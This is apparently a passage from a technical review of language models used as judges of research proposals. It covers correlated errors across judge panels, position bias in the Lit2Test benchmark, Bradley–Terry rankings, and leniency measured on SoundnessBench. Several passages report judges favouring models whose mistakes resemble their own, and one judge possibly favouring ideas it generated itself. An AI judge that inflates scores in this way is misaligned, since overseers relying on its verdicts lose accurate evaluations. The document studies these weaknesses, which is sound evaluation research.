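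A rubric for research questions includes both kinds of criterion. It is fairly easy to verify whether a certificate names an observation that would contradict its hypothesis, but harder to verify whether the question is original or worth asking. If the pattern seen with everyday questions also holds for research questions, agreement between judges should justify more confidence in falsifiability scores than in novelty scores, even when the agreement coefficients are the same.

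A small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), found a starker contrast. When three models and three people rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people. Each model's correlation with the people's average score was between 0.16 and 0.33. The study concludes that the models followed a consistent pattern of their own, which did not match human judgment. That is probably right, but the human average is an unreliable standard here. If a single rater's reliability is only 0.09, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with the average of three raters is at most about 0.5. The models' correlations are still low compared with that limit, though not as low as they seem when compared with 1.

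### Shared errors across models

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, even though different companies build them. Multiple-choice questions test this cleanly because a model can be wrong in several ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

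Kim and colleagues found that two models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for company and architecture. The judges on a panel of the best available models are therefore likely to make similar mistakes.

The same study includes a task closer to rating research questions. Twenty models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared each score with a human rating. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human rating correlated at about 0.65. The human ratings may account for some of this correlation, since a careless rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

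In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. They used a statistic like Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for each model's accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

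Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, but there is an obvious mechanism, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as right.

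Judging research questions is prone to the same failure. IdeaSpark's abandoned proposal repeated a 2025 proof. If that proof was missing from two judges' training data, both could easily have called the proposal novel, and their agreement would have reflected only the shared gap.

### What a panel of judges gains

A common remedy is a *panel*, which combines the scores or votes of several judges, usually from different model families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine judges from seven families to test how much this helps. In the main task, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common one among 100 people.

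Kohli converted the size of the panel into a number of *effective votes*, meaning the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A panel's effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors were unrelated, φ would be 0 and nine judges would have nine independent votes. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges had the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, no number of judges could have the equivalent of more than about 2.6.

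The nine-judge panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Panels can still be useful. The average judge in the main task was right about 67.5% of the time, and the panel beat that by more than four points. Kohli notes that an earlier study in favour of panels also compared them with the average judge rather than the best one. This is often the more realistic comparison, because nobody can identify the best judge without reference answers. A developer who has none can reasonably use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

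Mixing judges from different model families did little to make their errors independent. With only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors. These tasks all had a fixed set of answers, so the numbers may differ for open-ended scoring.

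Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 judges on the same kinds of task and still found only about two effective votes. They also measured how well a panel reproduces the spread of human opinion, which matters when experts can reasonably disagree. On this measure, 32 judges matched 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task, and more judges would have improved the result only slightly.

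Choosing panel members carefully helped somewhat. Li and colleagues began with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with individually weaker but less redundant judges. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They selected and tested the panels on the same items, so developers should expect smaller gains on new ones. The method also requires human labels.

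For numerical scores, the correlation between judges roughly indicates how much a panel could improve on a single judge. If all the judges are equally good and correlate with one another at r, averaging any number of them can multiply a single judge's correlation with expert opinion by at most 1/√r. For the acceptable-language scores, r was 0.356, so the maximum multiplier is about 1.7, which is why averaging helped there. For judges that agree as closely as DeepSeek and Gemini did on Wang's packages, the maximum is about 1.08, so averaging could raise a correlation with experts of 0.50 to no more than 0.54. When two judges agree closely, there is therefore little reason to add a third of the same kind.

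Panels seem to do better when judges have something concrete to mark against. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The gain appeared when the judges had the full grading context. A plausible explanation is that detailed marking guidance corrects errors the models share, leaving mostly individual errors that averaging can remove.

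The rule for combining votes also matters. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used a panel of four models from different providers and counted a two-two tie as a pass. The panel agreed with the clinicians no more closely than a smaller set of judges would have. Requiring a unanimous pass looked better, but the sample had only 50 items, and the study presents the unanimous rule as something to test.

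Nobody can write a model answer for an open research question, but a developer can give the judges evidence they might otherwise lack. *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores research hypotheses with a panel of three models from different developers. Its software searches for earlier papers related to each hypothesis, and every judge must justify its originality score against those papers instead of relying on memory. For each dimension, the benchmark discards the highest of the three scores and averages the other two, which limits the influence of one generous judge.

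Mo and colleagues also tested the panel on landmark papers, rewritten as short hypotheses in the benchmark's format. The panel scored these between 1.00 and 2.24 points above the models' average on a ten-point scale. This is some evidence that the scores are valid, which agreement between the judges is not. The evidence would be stronger if the test used successful papers too recent or obscure for the judges to recognise, since a model could score a landmark paper highly by recognising it, without being able to identify an important new idea.

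## Comparing certificates in pairs and testing the judge

Paired comparisons can distinguish between certificates whose rubric scores cluster near the top of the scale. Lit2Test, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, compares pairs of proposals that each name a result that would falsify them. The researchers also tested the judge by damaging proposals in known ways and checking whether its verdict changed. These tests give evidence of validity that agreement between judges can't.

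### How Lit2Test works

Each task starts from a *neighbourhood*, a set of four related machine-learning papers that leave some question open. Wang and colleagues built 200 neighbourhoods from 800 papers. A model receives each paper's title and abstract, a limitation that reviewers noted, a statement of the open problem and a limit on resources. For the neighbourhood on long documents, for example, the proposed test may use only public datasets and openly available models, and at most eight days of computing on one high-end graphics chip.

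GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote one six-field proposal per neighbourhood. The four proposals for each neighbourhood form six pairs, giving the benchmark 1,200 pairs in total. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote none of the proposals and was not shown which model had written each one. For each pair, it read the material on the four papers and the two proposals, then answered A, B or tie. Its instructions were to favour proposals with a specific hypothesis, a small feasible test, a metric suited to the mechanism and clear supporting and falsifying results, and to penalise large, unfocused programmes.

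Lit2Test has no answer key. Some other benchmarks score an idea by how closely it matches a later published paper, which penalises good ideas that nobody pursued. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the long-document neighbourhood, the winner depended on which later paper they used as the key.

### Position bias and order folding

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour a proposal because of where it appears in the prompt. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measured it in 15 models with more than 150,000 evaluations. On one set of general questions, GPT-4 picked the same answer in both orders 82% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on one benchmark and towards the first on another, so a fixed correction wouldn't work.

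Wang and colleagues deal with position bias by *order folding*, which combines the verdicts from the two orders into one outcome. If the judge answers A and then B after the swap, it has picked the same proposal both times, and that proposal wins. If it answers with the same letter twice, or declares a tie in either order, the pair counts as order-sensitive.

This only works if the proposals really change places. In 65 early cases they didn't, which would have made a consistent preference look like a reversal. Wang and colleagues found the fault and reran those cases before the analysis.

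Of the 1,200 pairs, 950 had a stable winner and 250 (21%) were order-sensitive. Order-sensitive pairs were more common in close contests. There were 72 in the 200 pairs between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 16 between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the most lopsided match. Shi and colleagues also found that judges became more consistent as the gap in quality grew. Both studies, though, measured that gap from the judges' own verdicts.

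The 250 order-sensitive cases include different behaviours. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of news summaries, separates reversals, ties in only one order and ties in both. A judge that declares a tie in both orders is consistent, since it may rate the two texts as equally good.

Allowing ties can also raise the total disagreement between the two orders. With the article placed before the summaries, GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict on 27% of pairs when it had to choose a winner. When it could declare a tie, it reversed its verdict on only 13%, but on another 26% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39%. The 21% in Lit2Test is therefore not comparable with the reversal rates of 24% to 53% that Zarei and colleagues found when judges had to choose a winner.

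Some order-sensitive cases are probably due to chance. Lit2Test's judge ran at temperature 1.0, where a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and judged each order only once. Suppose a judge has no position bias and never declares a tie, but each verdict has a 5% chance of departing from its usual choice. Its two verdicts on a pair would conflict 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, making about 114 of 1,200 pairs order-sensitive.

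The real rate of such departures depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each at this temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, but position may explain some of this because the order of the answers varied between trials. Shi and colleagues found that the most capable judges gave their most common verdict more than 95% of the time. Running each order several times would help separate chance from position bias. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

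Order folding doesn't correct other biases. A judge that always picks the longer proposal will pick the same one in both orders, so every pair will look stable. In Zarei and colleagues' study of summaries, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before they equalised the lengths and 57% afterwards. Lit2Test caps the length of proposals but doesn't equalise it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is somewhat reassuring, but they tested it on answers to general questions.

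### From verdicts to a ranking

Wang and colleagues turn the outcomes into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each competitor a single strength, u. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Two models with equal strengths each have a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change any model's chance of winning, so a common way to fix the scale is to make the strengths sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

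The published strengths are 1.26 for GPT-5.2, 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −0.73 for GLM-5 and −1.28 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 leads Claude by 0.52, so it should win about 63% of their comparisons (1 / (1 + e^−0.52)).

The judge consistently preferred GPT-5.2's proposal in 90 of those 200 pairs and Claude's in 38. The other 72 pairs were order-sensitive. GPT-5.2 therefore won 70% of the 128 stable pairs. If each order-sensitive pair counts as half a win for each side, GPT-5.2 has 90 + 36 = 126 wins out of 200, or 63%.

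| First model against second | Wins, losses, order-sensitive | First model's share of stable cases | Share with ties at half | Share implied by strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90, 38, 72 | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2, GLM-5 | 154, 7, 39 | 96% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180, 4, 16 | 98% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 | 143, 18, 39 | 89% | 81% | 81% |
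| Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 166, 11, 23 | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93, 46, 61 | 67% | 62% | 63% |

The published strengths don't match a fit to the stable cases only, which is how Wang and colleagues describe them. In all six match-ups, they imply a share within two percentage points of the share calculated by counting ties as half a win. Fitting only the 950 stable cases gives strengths of about 1.91, 1.00, −1.10 and −1.80, and a 71% chance that GPT-5.2 beats Claude. The order of the models is the same either way, but anyone who takes the published strengths as a description of the stable cases will underestimate how often the stronger model won them.

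Both percentages are valid, but they measure different things. The 70% is GPT-5.2's win rate when the judge had a stable preference. The 63% covers all the pairs and counts unresolved ones as ties. Shi and colleagues prefer to count inconsistent verdicts as ties because dropping them hides cases where two answers are of similar quality. The lower figure is less likely to mislead someone who wants to know how much better GPT-5.2's proposals are.

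The plain Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls counting a tie as half a win for each side a common heuristic, and recommends models that represent ties explicitly, such as the Davidson model, which adds a parameter for them.

Another limitation is that a single strength per model cannot represent a cycle, in which X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z and Z usually beats X. Lit2Test's results contain no such cycle, since each model won more stable cases than it lost against every model ranked below it.

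### How firm the ranking is

Wang and colleagues used a *bootstrap* to test how much the ranking depends on which pairs happened to be in the benchmark. They drew 1,200 cases at random from the original 1,200, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They did this 10,000 times and got the same order every time.

The six pairs from one neighbourhood aren't independent, because one outstanding proposal can win three of them. The researchers therefore repeated the bootstrap, resampling whole neighbourhoods. The confidence intervals became 11% to 27% wider, but the order again never changed. This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a few lucky pairs. The bootstrap can't reveal a bias in the judge, though. If Gemini's judgments are biased towards GPT-5.2's writing style, that bias affects every bootstrap sample.

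The order-sensitive cases are a greater threat to the ranking. Counting them all as ties leaves the ranking unchanged. Wang and colleagues also tried an adversarial assignment, in which the lower-ranked model wins every order-sensitive case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then beats GPT-5.2 by 110 to 90, and DeepSeek-V3.2 beats GLM-5 by 107 to 93. The top two models still beat the bottom two, with the closest match ending 143 to 57.

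The adversarial assignment is very pessimistic. Claude would need to win at least 63 of the 72 order-sensitive cases to overtake GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek would need to win 55 of 61 to overtake GLM-5. If these cases are close contests, such lopsided splits are unlikely. Even so, the division into two tiers is much more secure than the order within each tier.

A second judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, came from a different model family from the first judge, Gemini, and all four contestants. It repeated all 2,400 comparisons and produced the same ranking, though in 220 cases its verdict depended on the order in which the two certificates appeared. It also placed the top two models closer together. Counting each tie as half a win, GPT-5.2 had 487.5 wins out of 600 and Claude had 414 under Gemini, compared with 485.5 and 458.5 under Doubao.

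On the 950 pairs for which Gemini had a stable winner, the two judges agreed on 1,635 of 1,900 individual verdicts, or 86.1%. Doubao picked Gemini's winner in both orders on 759 of those 950 pairs, or 79.9%. Both figures leave out the 250 pairs on which Gemini was inconsistent. Those pairs are probably the hardest, so agreement over the whole benchmark may well be lower. The two judges may also share errors, as judges from different companies often do.

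### Damaging proposals on purpose

A judge that can assess a proposal should notice when someone makes it worse. Wang and colleagues took 20 cases and damaged one field at a time: the grounding in the literature, the decisive metric or the falsifying result. The judge then compared each damaged proposal with the clean one in both orders, for 40 comparisons per field.

They began with obvious defects, then tried subtle ones that a careless author might plausibly write. A subtle defect changes the wording as well as the content, so a judge might simply react to the new wording. To rule this out, the researchers also made a *sham edit*, which rewrites the field in a similar style without making it worse. In the long-document example, the different versions of the falsifying result might look like this (the wording is illustrative):

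| Version | Falsifying result |
|---|---|
| Clean | With equal amounts of retrieved text, retrieving first does not lower the rate of unsupported claims. |
| Obvious defect | The results are disappointing. |
| Subtle defect | Retrieving first does not raise overall accuracy. |
| Sham edit | Given the same amount of text, a model that retrieves first makes unsupported claims just as often. |

The subtle version sounds reasonable, but it replaces the decisive metric with overall accuracy.

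The *sham-adjusted preference* is the share of comparisons that the clean proposal wins against the version with the subtle defect, minus the share it wins against the version with the sham edit. A value of 0 would mean the judge reacted no more to the defect than to a harmless rewrite.

| Damaged field | Clean wins against obvious defect | Score drop from obvious defect (0–4 scale) | Sham-adjusted preference, with 95% interval |
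|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 40 of 40 | 1.73 | 0.55 (0.45–0.65) |
| Decisive metric | 40 of 40 | 2.00 | 0.78 (0.66–0.89) |
| Falsifiability | 40 of 40 | 1.95 | 0.54 (0.43–0.65) |

The judge never missed an obvious defect, and its scores for the undamaged fields barely moved. It also called a tie in all 120 comparisons between a clean proposal and a sham edit, which changed only the wording. It was much less reliable on subtle defects, and when one was in the falsifying result, it failed to prefer the clean proposal in almost half of the comparisons. Real competing proposals differ throughout, not in a single field as in these tests, so a subtle flaw would probably be even easier to miss.

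The subtle defects were hard to make. Eight of the 20 cases needed replacements because the first attempts didn't read naturally. Two automated validators agreed on which field a defect targeted in only 65.6% of checks. Some of the defects the judge appeared to miss may therefore not have been clear defects.

In another control, Wang and colleagues presented the same content either in six labelled fields or as continuous prose, and they report that the format alone didn't change the verdict. This suggests that a tidy certificate doesn't win by looking organised, at least when the content is identical. They don't give counts for this control, so it's hard to say how small an effect it could have detected.

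The researchers also hid eight crude proposals, built from keywords and a template, among the real ones. The judge preferred the real proposal every time, which shows only that it can reject very poor work.

### Missing and faulty falsifiers

The judge rejected every proposal with an obviously faulty falsifier. However, it didn't systematically prefer complete proposals to ones that left the falsifier field empty, even though its instructions asked for clear falsifying outcomes. An agent would therefore do better to leave the field blank than to fill it in badly.

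There are at least two plausible explanations. The first is that language models are much better at finding errors than at noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using eight designs for a judge that reads the transcript of a consultation and scores the clinical note. They measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below an intact copy, where 0.5 is chance. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained added or altered information, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The researchers suggest this is because an omission gives the judge no text to check.

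*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in models that reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries the researchers planted. The two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted entries. The largest restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five additions per list when nothing was missing.

A missing falsifier should be easier to notice in Lit2Test, because it leaves one of six fields empty and the complete version is right beside it. This makes the second explanation, that the rest of the proposal often implies the missing falsifier, more plausible. For example, if the supporting result is that unsupported claims become rarer, a reader can infer that the hypothesis fails if they don't. Leaving out the falsifier then removes little information, whereas a faulty one contradicts the rest of the proposal. If this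 explanation is right, it is reasonable for the judge not to favor the complete version over the one with the missing falsifier.

To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could remove the falsifier from proposals in which nothing else implies it, such as those that predict a threshold without specifying the range to be tested. If the judge still didn't penalize the proposals, omission blindness would be the better explanation.

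Software can catch an empty field, as Lit2Test's format check and FirstResearch's gate both do. Omissions within a field are harder to find, such as a falsifier that never says which groups the test will compare. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts a note should contain and then check for each one, but their most sensitive method still caught only 37% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6% of complete notes. It missed deleted facts that were restated elsewhere in the note, and a falsifier that the supporting result implies poses much the same problem.

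### A minimum that most proposals meet

Falsifiability did little to separate the four models. Wang and colleagues had the judge score 90 pairs on five dimensions, showing it each pair in both orders. The judge reported a difference in falsifiability in only 33 of the 180 comparisons, and falsifiability alone decided just one comparison. The strongest signal was whether the test was small and feasible.

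The researchers conclude that falsifiability works as a minimum standard, which nearly all the proposals met. This fits the obvious-defect test, in which proposals below the standard always lost, and FirstResearch's benchmark, in which all four systems scored close to the maximum for falsifiability. The prompt required a falsifying result, so it isn't surprising that capable models supplied an acceptable one.

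The judge's limited sensitivity probably contributes too. It missed nearly half of the subtle defects in falsifiers, so some of its 147 ties on this dimension may hide real differences. Small, feasible tests were also prominent because the judge's prompt included an explicit instruction to reward them. A different prompt might have made another dimension the most important.

### The human check

Three final-year computer science undergraduates judged 90 of the model pairs, drawn from 20 neighbourhoods, without knowing which models had written the proposals. They had at most ten minutes per case. They also judged four pairs that contained a crude template proposal, and spotted it in 11 of 12 judgments.

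The headline agreement rate between the students and the judge is 87.2%, but it covers only 39 of the 90 pairs. The judge had a stable winner in 60 pairs, and the students reached a clear majority in 39 of those. Their choice matched the judge's in 34 and differed in five. The rate leaves out the 30 pairs where the judge had no stable winner and the 21 where it had one but the students had no clear majority.

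Even 87% agreement may mostly reflect the wide gap between the two tiers. Across the whole benchmark, 683 of the 950 stable cases compared a top-tier model with a bottom-tier one, and the top-tier model won 94% of them. Someone who always picked the top-tier model in those cases and guessed in the rest would agree with the judge on about 82% of stable cases. If the students' sample had a similar mix, their agreement is only slightly higher than that, and its 95% confidence interval, 77% to 97%, includes 82%.

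The win rates from the students' own comparisons show the same limit. They were 0.805 for GPT-5.2, 0.775 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.233 for GLM-5 and 0.214 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model appeared in about 45 pairs, so the gap between the top two is only one or two wins. The students' comparisons clearly support the division into tiers but provide almost no evidence about the order within each tier.

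The three raters also disagreed with one another a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for their choice of winner was 0.238, far below the usual minimum of 0.67. Taking the majority choice of only three raters removes only a little of this noise. Their written guidelines mirrored the judge's rubric, so any flaw in the rubric could have affected both their choices and the judge's. None of the three was a domain expert, and researchers who work on these problems might have chosen differently.

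## Leniency and missed flaws

*Leniency* is a judge's tendency to approve, or score highly, work that experts find weak. A judge that compares proposals well can still be too lenient when it assesses one proposal alone. This matters because an agent usually has to decide whether to run the test or drop the question. Leniency also occurs outside research. When models judged whether software agents had completed tasks on a computer, *OSReward* (2026) counted three wrong approvals for every wrong rejection.

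### Complete plans that don't test their claims

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal called MUTUD, for a speech-processing system that learns from sound and video together but needs only one of them in use. The hypothesis was that the system would outperform one trained on a single kind of input and need less computing than one that uses both. The plan had three tasks, standard datasets, sensible comparison systems and established measures of accuracy. However, it listed no measure of speed, memory or other computing demands, so it could not test whether the system needed less computing.

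GPT-5.4 flagged the missing measurements as an important omission but approved the plan because it had "no obvious fundamental flaws". Claude Opus 4.6 also flagged the omission, but suggested that the measurements "may be implicitly covered" and approved the plan. Human reviewers had given the actual paper a low score for soundness, mainly because of unfair comparisons and missing analyses.

Another proposal, FreeLM, described a small language model that would handle many tasks without separate training for each. The plan compared it with much larger models that had no special training on the test tasks, even though FreeLM's own training data included those tasks. A careful reader could infer this from a later experiment, which removes two of the tasks from the training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the methodology sound and raised no objection. GPT-5.4 listed several concerns about fairness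 but still approved the plan.

Ho and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to familiar datasets, comparisons and extra experiments than to a gap in testing the central claim. That is a mistake because other strengths don't make up for the missing test. For example, good accuracy measurements wouldn't test MUTUD's claim about the amount of computation required. A judge could make the same mistake with a research question certificate, since every field can look adequate while the minimal test measures the wrong thing.

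### How SoundnessBench works

SoundnessBench, published in May 2026, measures how often this happens. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted from 2022 to 2026 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR reviewers score soundness separately from a paper's overall rating. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labelled papers with an average soundness score of at least 3 out of 4 high-soundness and those with 2 or less low-soundness, and dropped the rest.

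They then turned each paper back into a proposal. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and the planned experiments, staying close to the original wording and leaving out results and any hint of acceptance. Two other models split each proposal into separate claims and checked them against the paper. The researchers kept a proposal only if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims. The final set has 1,099 proposals, 458 low-soundness and 641 high-soundness.

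Twelve models read each hypothesis and plan, wrote a justification and answered "low" or "high". The standard prompt described the two labels. A strict prompt told the judge to answer "low" unless the plan was clearly strong, and to count missing information against it.

| | Standard prompt: low-soundness approved | Standard prompt: high-soundness approved | Strict prompt: low-soundness approved | Strict prompt: high-soundness approved |
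|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |

Under the standard prompt, nine of the twelve models approved more than 70% of the low-soundness proposals. Under the strict prompt, these *false approvals* became much rarer, but *false rejections* of high-soundness proposals rose from 8% to 64%. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals, which makes it useless as a filter. Claude Opus 4.6 balanced the two errors much better.

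To test whether the strict prompt was catching real flaws that the reviewers had overlooked, Ho and colleagues looked only at high-soundness papers that ICLR had also selected for a talk or other distinction. The strict prompt still rejected 61% of them.

### Why a stricter prompt may not improve judgment

Suppose a judge rates the strength of each proposal and approves those above a threshold. Sound proposals tend to get higher ratings than unsound ones, but the ratings overlap, so raising the threshold rejects more of both. The judge can make one error less often (approving unsound proposals or rejecting sound ones) without making the other more often only if its ratings separate the two groups better, which means that its *discrimination* has improved.

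Signal detection theory measures the two things separately. In the form given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), with H as the share of sound proposals approved and F as the share of unsound ones approved,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discrimination is d′, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell the groups apart. The threshold is c, which is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. Applying the formulas to SoundnessBench gives:

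| | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 1.04 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 1.33 | −1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 1.01 | 0.08 |

Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 made half as many false approvals as Claude because it had a higher threshold for approval, not because it was better at telling good plans from bad. The strict prompt moved Claude's threshold close to the one GPT-5.4 already had, and the two then performed similarly. Ho and colleagues' summary measure of accuracy for Claude rose from 60.2 to 69.1, but the increase reflects the change in threshold rather than better judgment.

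GPT-5.4 and its smaller version made no false approvals under the strict prompt, which leaves d′ undefined. For the other ten models, average d′ fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The formula assumes that impressions of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

Studies of other tasks suggest the same. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written under prompts meant to bias their answers. In the 14 comparisons where the answers weren't already nearly all the same, the prompts reliably shifted the threshold for calling a text AI-written every time, but reliably changed how well the models told AI-written texts from others only three times. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, moved the threshold after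 the scoring. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had rated 11,513 ICLR submissions from their abstracts, and a cut-off of 6 out of 10 rejected only 0.5% of the papers that reviewers scored below 6. Choosing a cut-off that rejected the right share raised Cohen's kappa from 0.004 to 0.112, which is still very low because changing the cut-off didn't change the model's poor ranking of the papers.

A prompt can also shift the threshold by accident. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge marked answers to questions about videos after reading worked examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. It was no stricter than people when most of the examples were rejections.

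Current models also differ in their thresholds. *InsightPro* (November 2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score research ideas for soundness on a five-point scale. For seven idea-generating systems, Astra's averages ran from 3.46 to 4.01 and Claude's from 3.11 to 3.48. A cut-off of 3.5 would pass six of the seven averages under Astra and none under Claude. Astra had also generated the ideas, so it may have favoured its own output.

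### What the two errors cost

Whether a judge should be strict depends on how many proposals are sound and how serious each kind of error is. As an example, the average rates from SoundnessBench can be applied to a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound.

| | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
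| No judge | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Standard prompt | 92 | 666 | 12% |
| Strict prompt | 36 | 179 | 17% |

Neither prompt much improves the mix of sound and flawed proposals. Compared with the standard prompt, the strict one avoids 487 wasted experiments but loses 56 sound proposals, so it is the better choice only if losing a sound proposal is less than about nine times as bad as wasting an experiment.

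*Toward Auto-Research* (2026) argues for leniency at an early gate, since a false approval wastes at most one line of experiments and later checks will examine the proposal again. Its system even approves a proposal when the judge's answer is missing or unreadable. This is sensible when a minimal test takes a few minutes in a gridworld, but much less so when it takes months in a laboratory. Leniency also relies on the later checks to catch what the first one missed, which is doubtful if they use similar models.

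### The objection that reviewers saw the results

ICLR reviewers read finished papers, so they may have given a low soundness score because the execution was careless or the results didn't support the claims. In those cases, a judge that approved the original plan would not have made a mistake.

Ho and colleagues recruited 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals. One researcher with relevant expertise read each proposal and saw only what the models saw. Under the standard prompt, the models' average rate of false approvals on these proposals was 65.3% with the reviewers' labels and 64.8% with the researchers' labels.

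The published rates also make it possible to reconstruct how the two sets of labels compare:

| | Researchers: unsound | Researchers: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: low-soundness | 191 | 17 |
| Reviewers: high-soundness | 50 | 69 |

The researchers confirmed 92% of the low-soundness labels from the plan alone. The evidence of leniency depends on those labels, so the objection only slightly weakens it. The objection is stronger for the high-soundness labels, of which the researchers confirmed only 58%. Good results may have swayed reviewers, or the extraction may have dropped details that made a plan convincing. The rate of false rejections is therefore less certain, though the strict prompt also rejected about two-thirds of the proposals that the researchers called sound.

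With only one opinion per proposal, we can't tell how often two researchers would agree. The researchers may also have applied a higher standard than the models did, since they rejected 74% of what they read. Ho and colleagues suggest that some models rate a plan "high" as long as it isn't fundamentally flawed. If so, part of the leniency is a disagreement about what "high" means.

Giving models the whole paper doesn't reliably remove leniency. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by models gave higher soundness scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that the models' scores barely rose as papers got better. Leniency varies by model. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covered 300 ICLR submissions, Gemini rated some rejected papers generously, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models rated rejected papers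 much as human reviewers did.

### Retrieval, model size and memory

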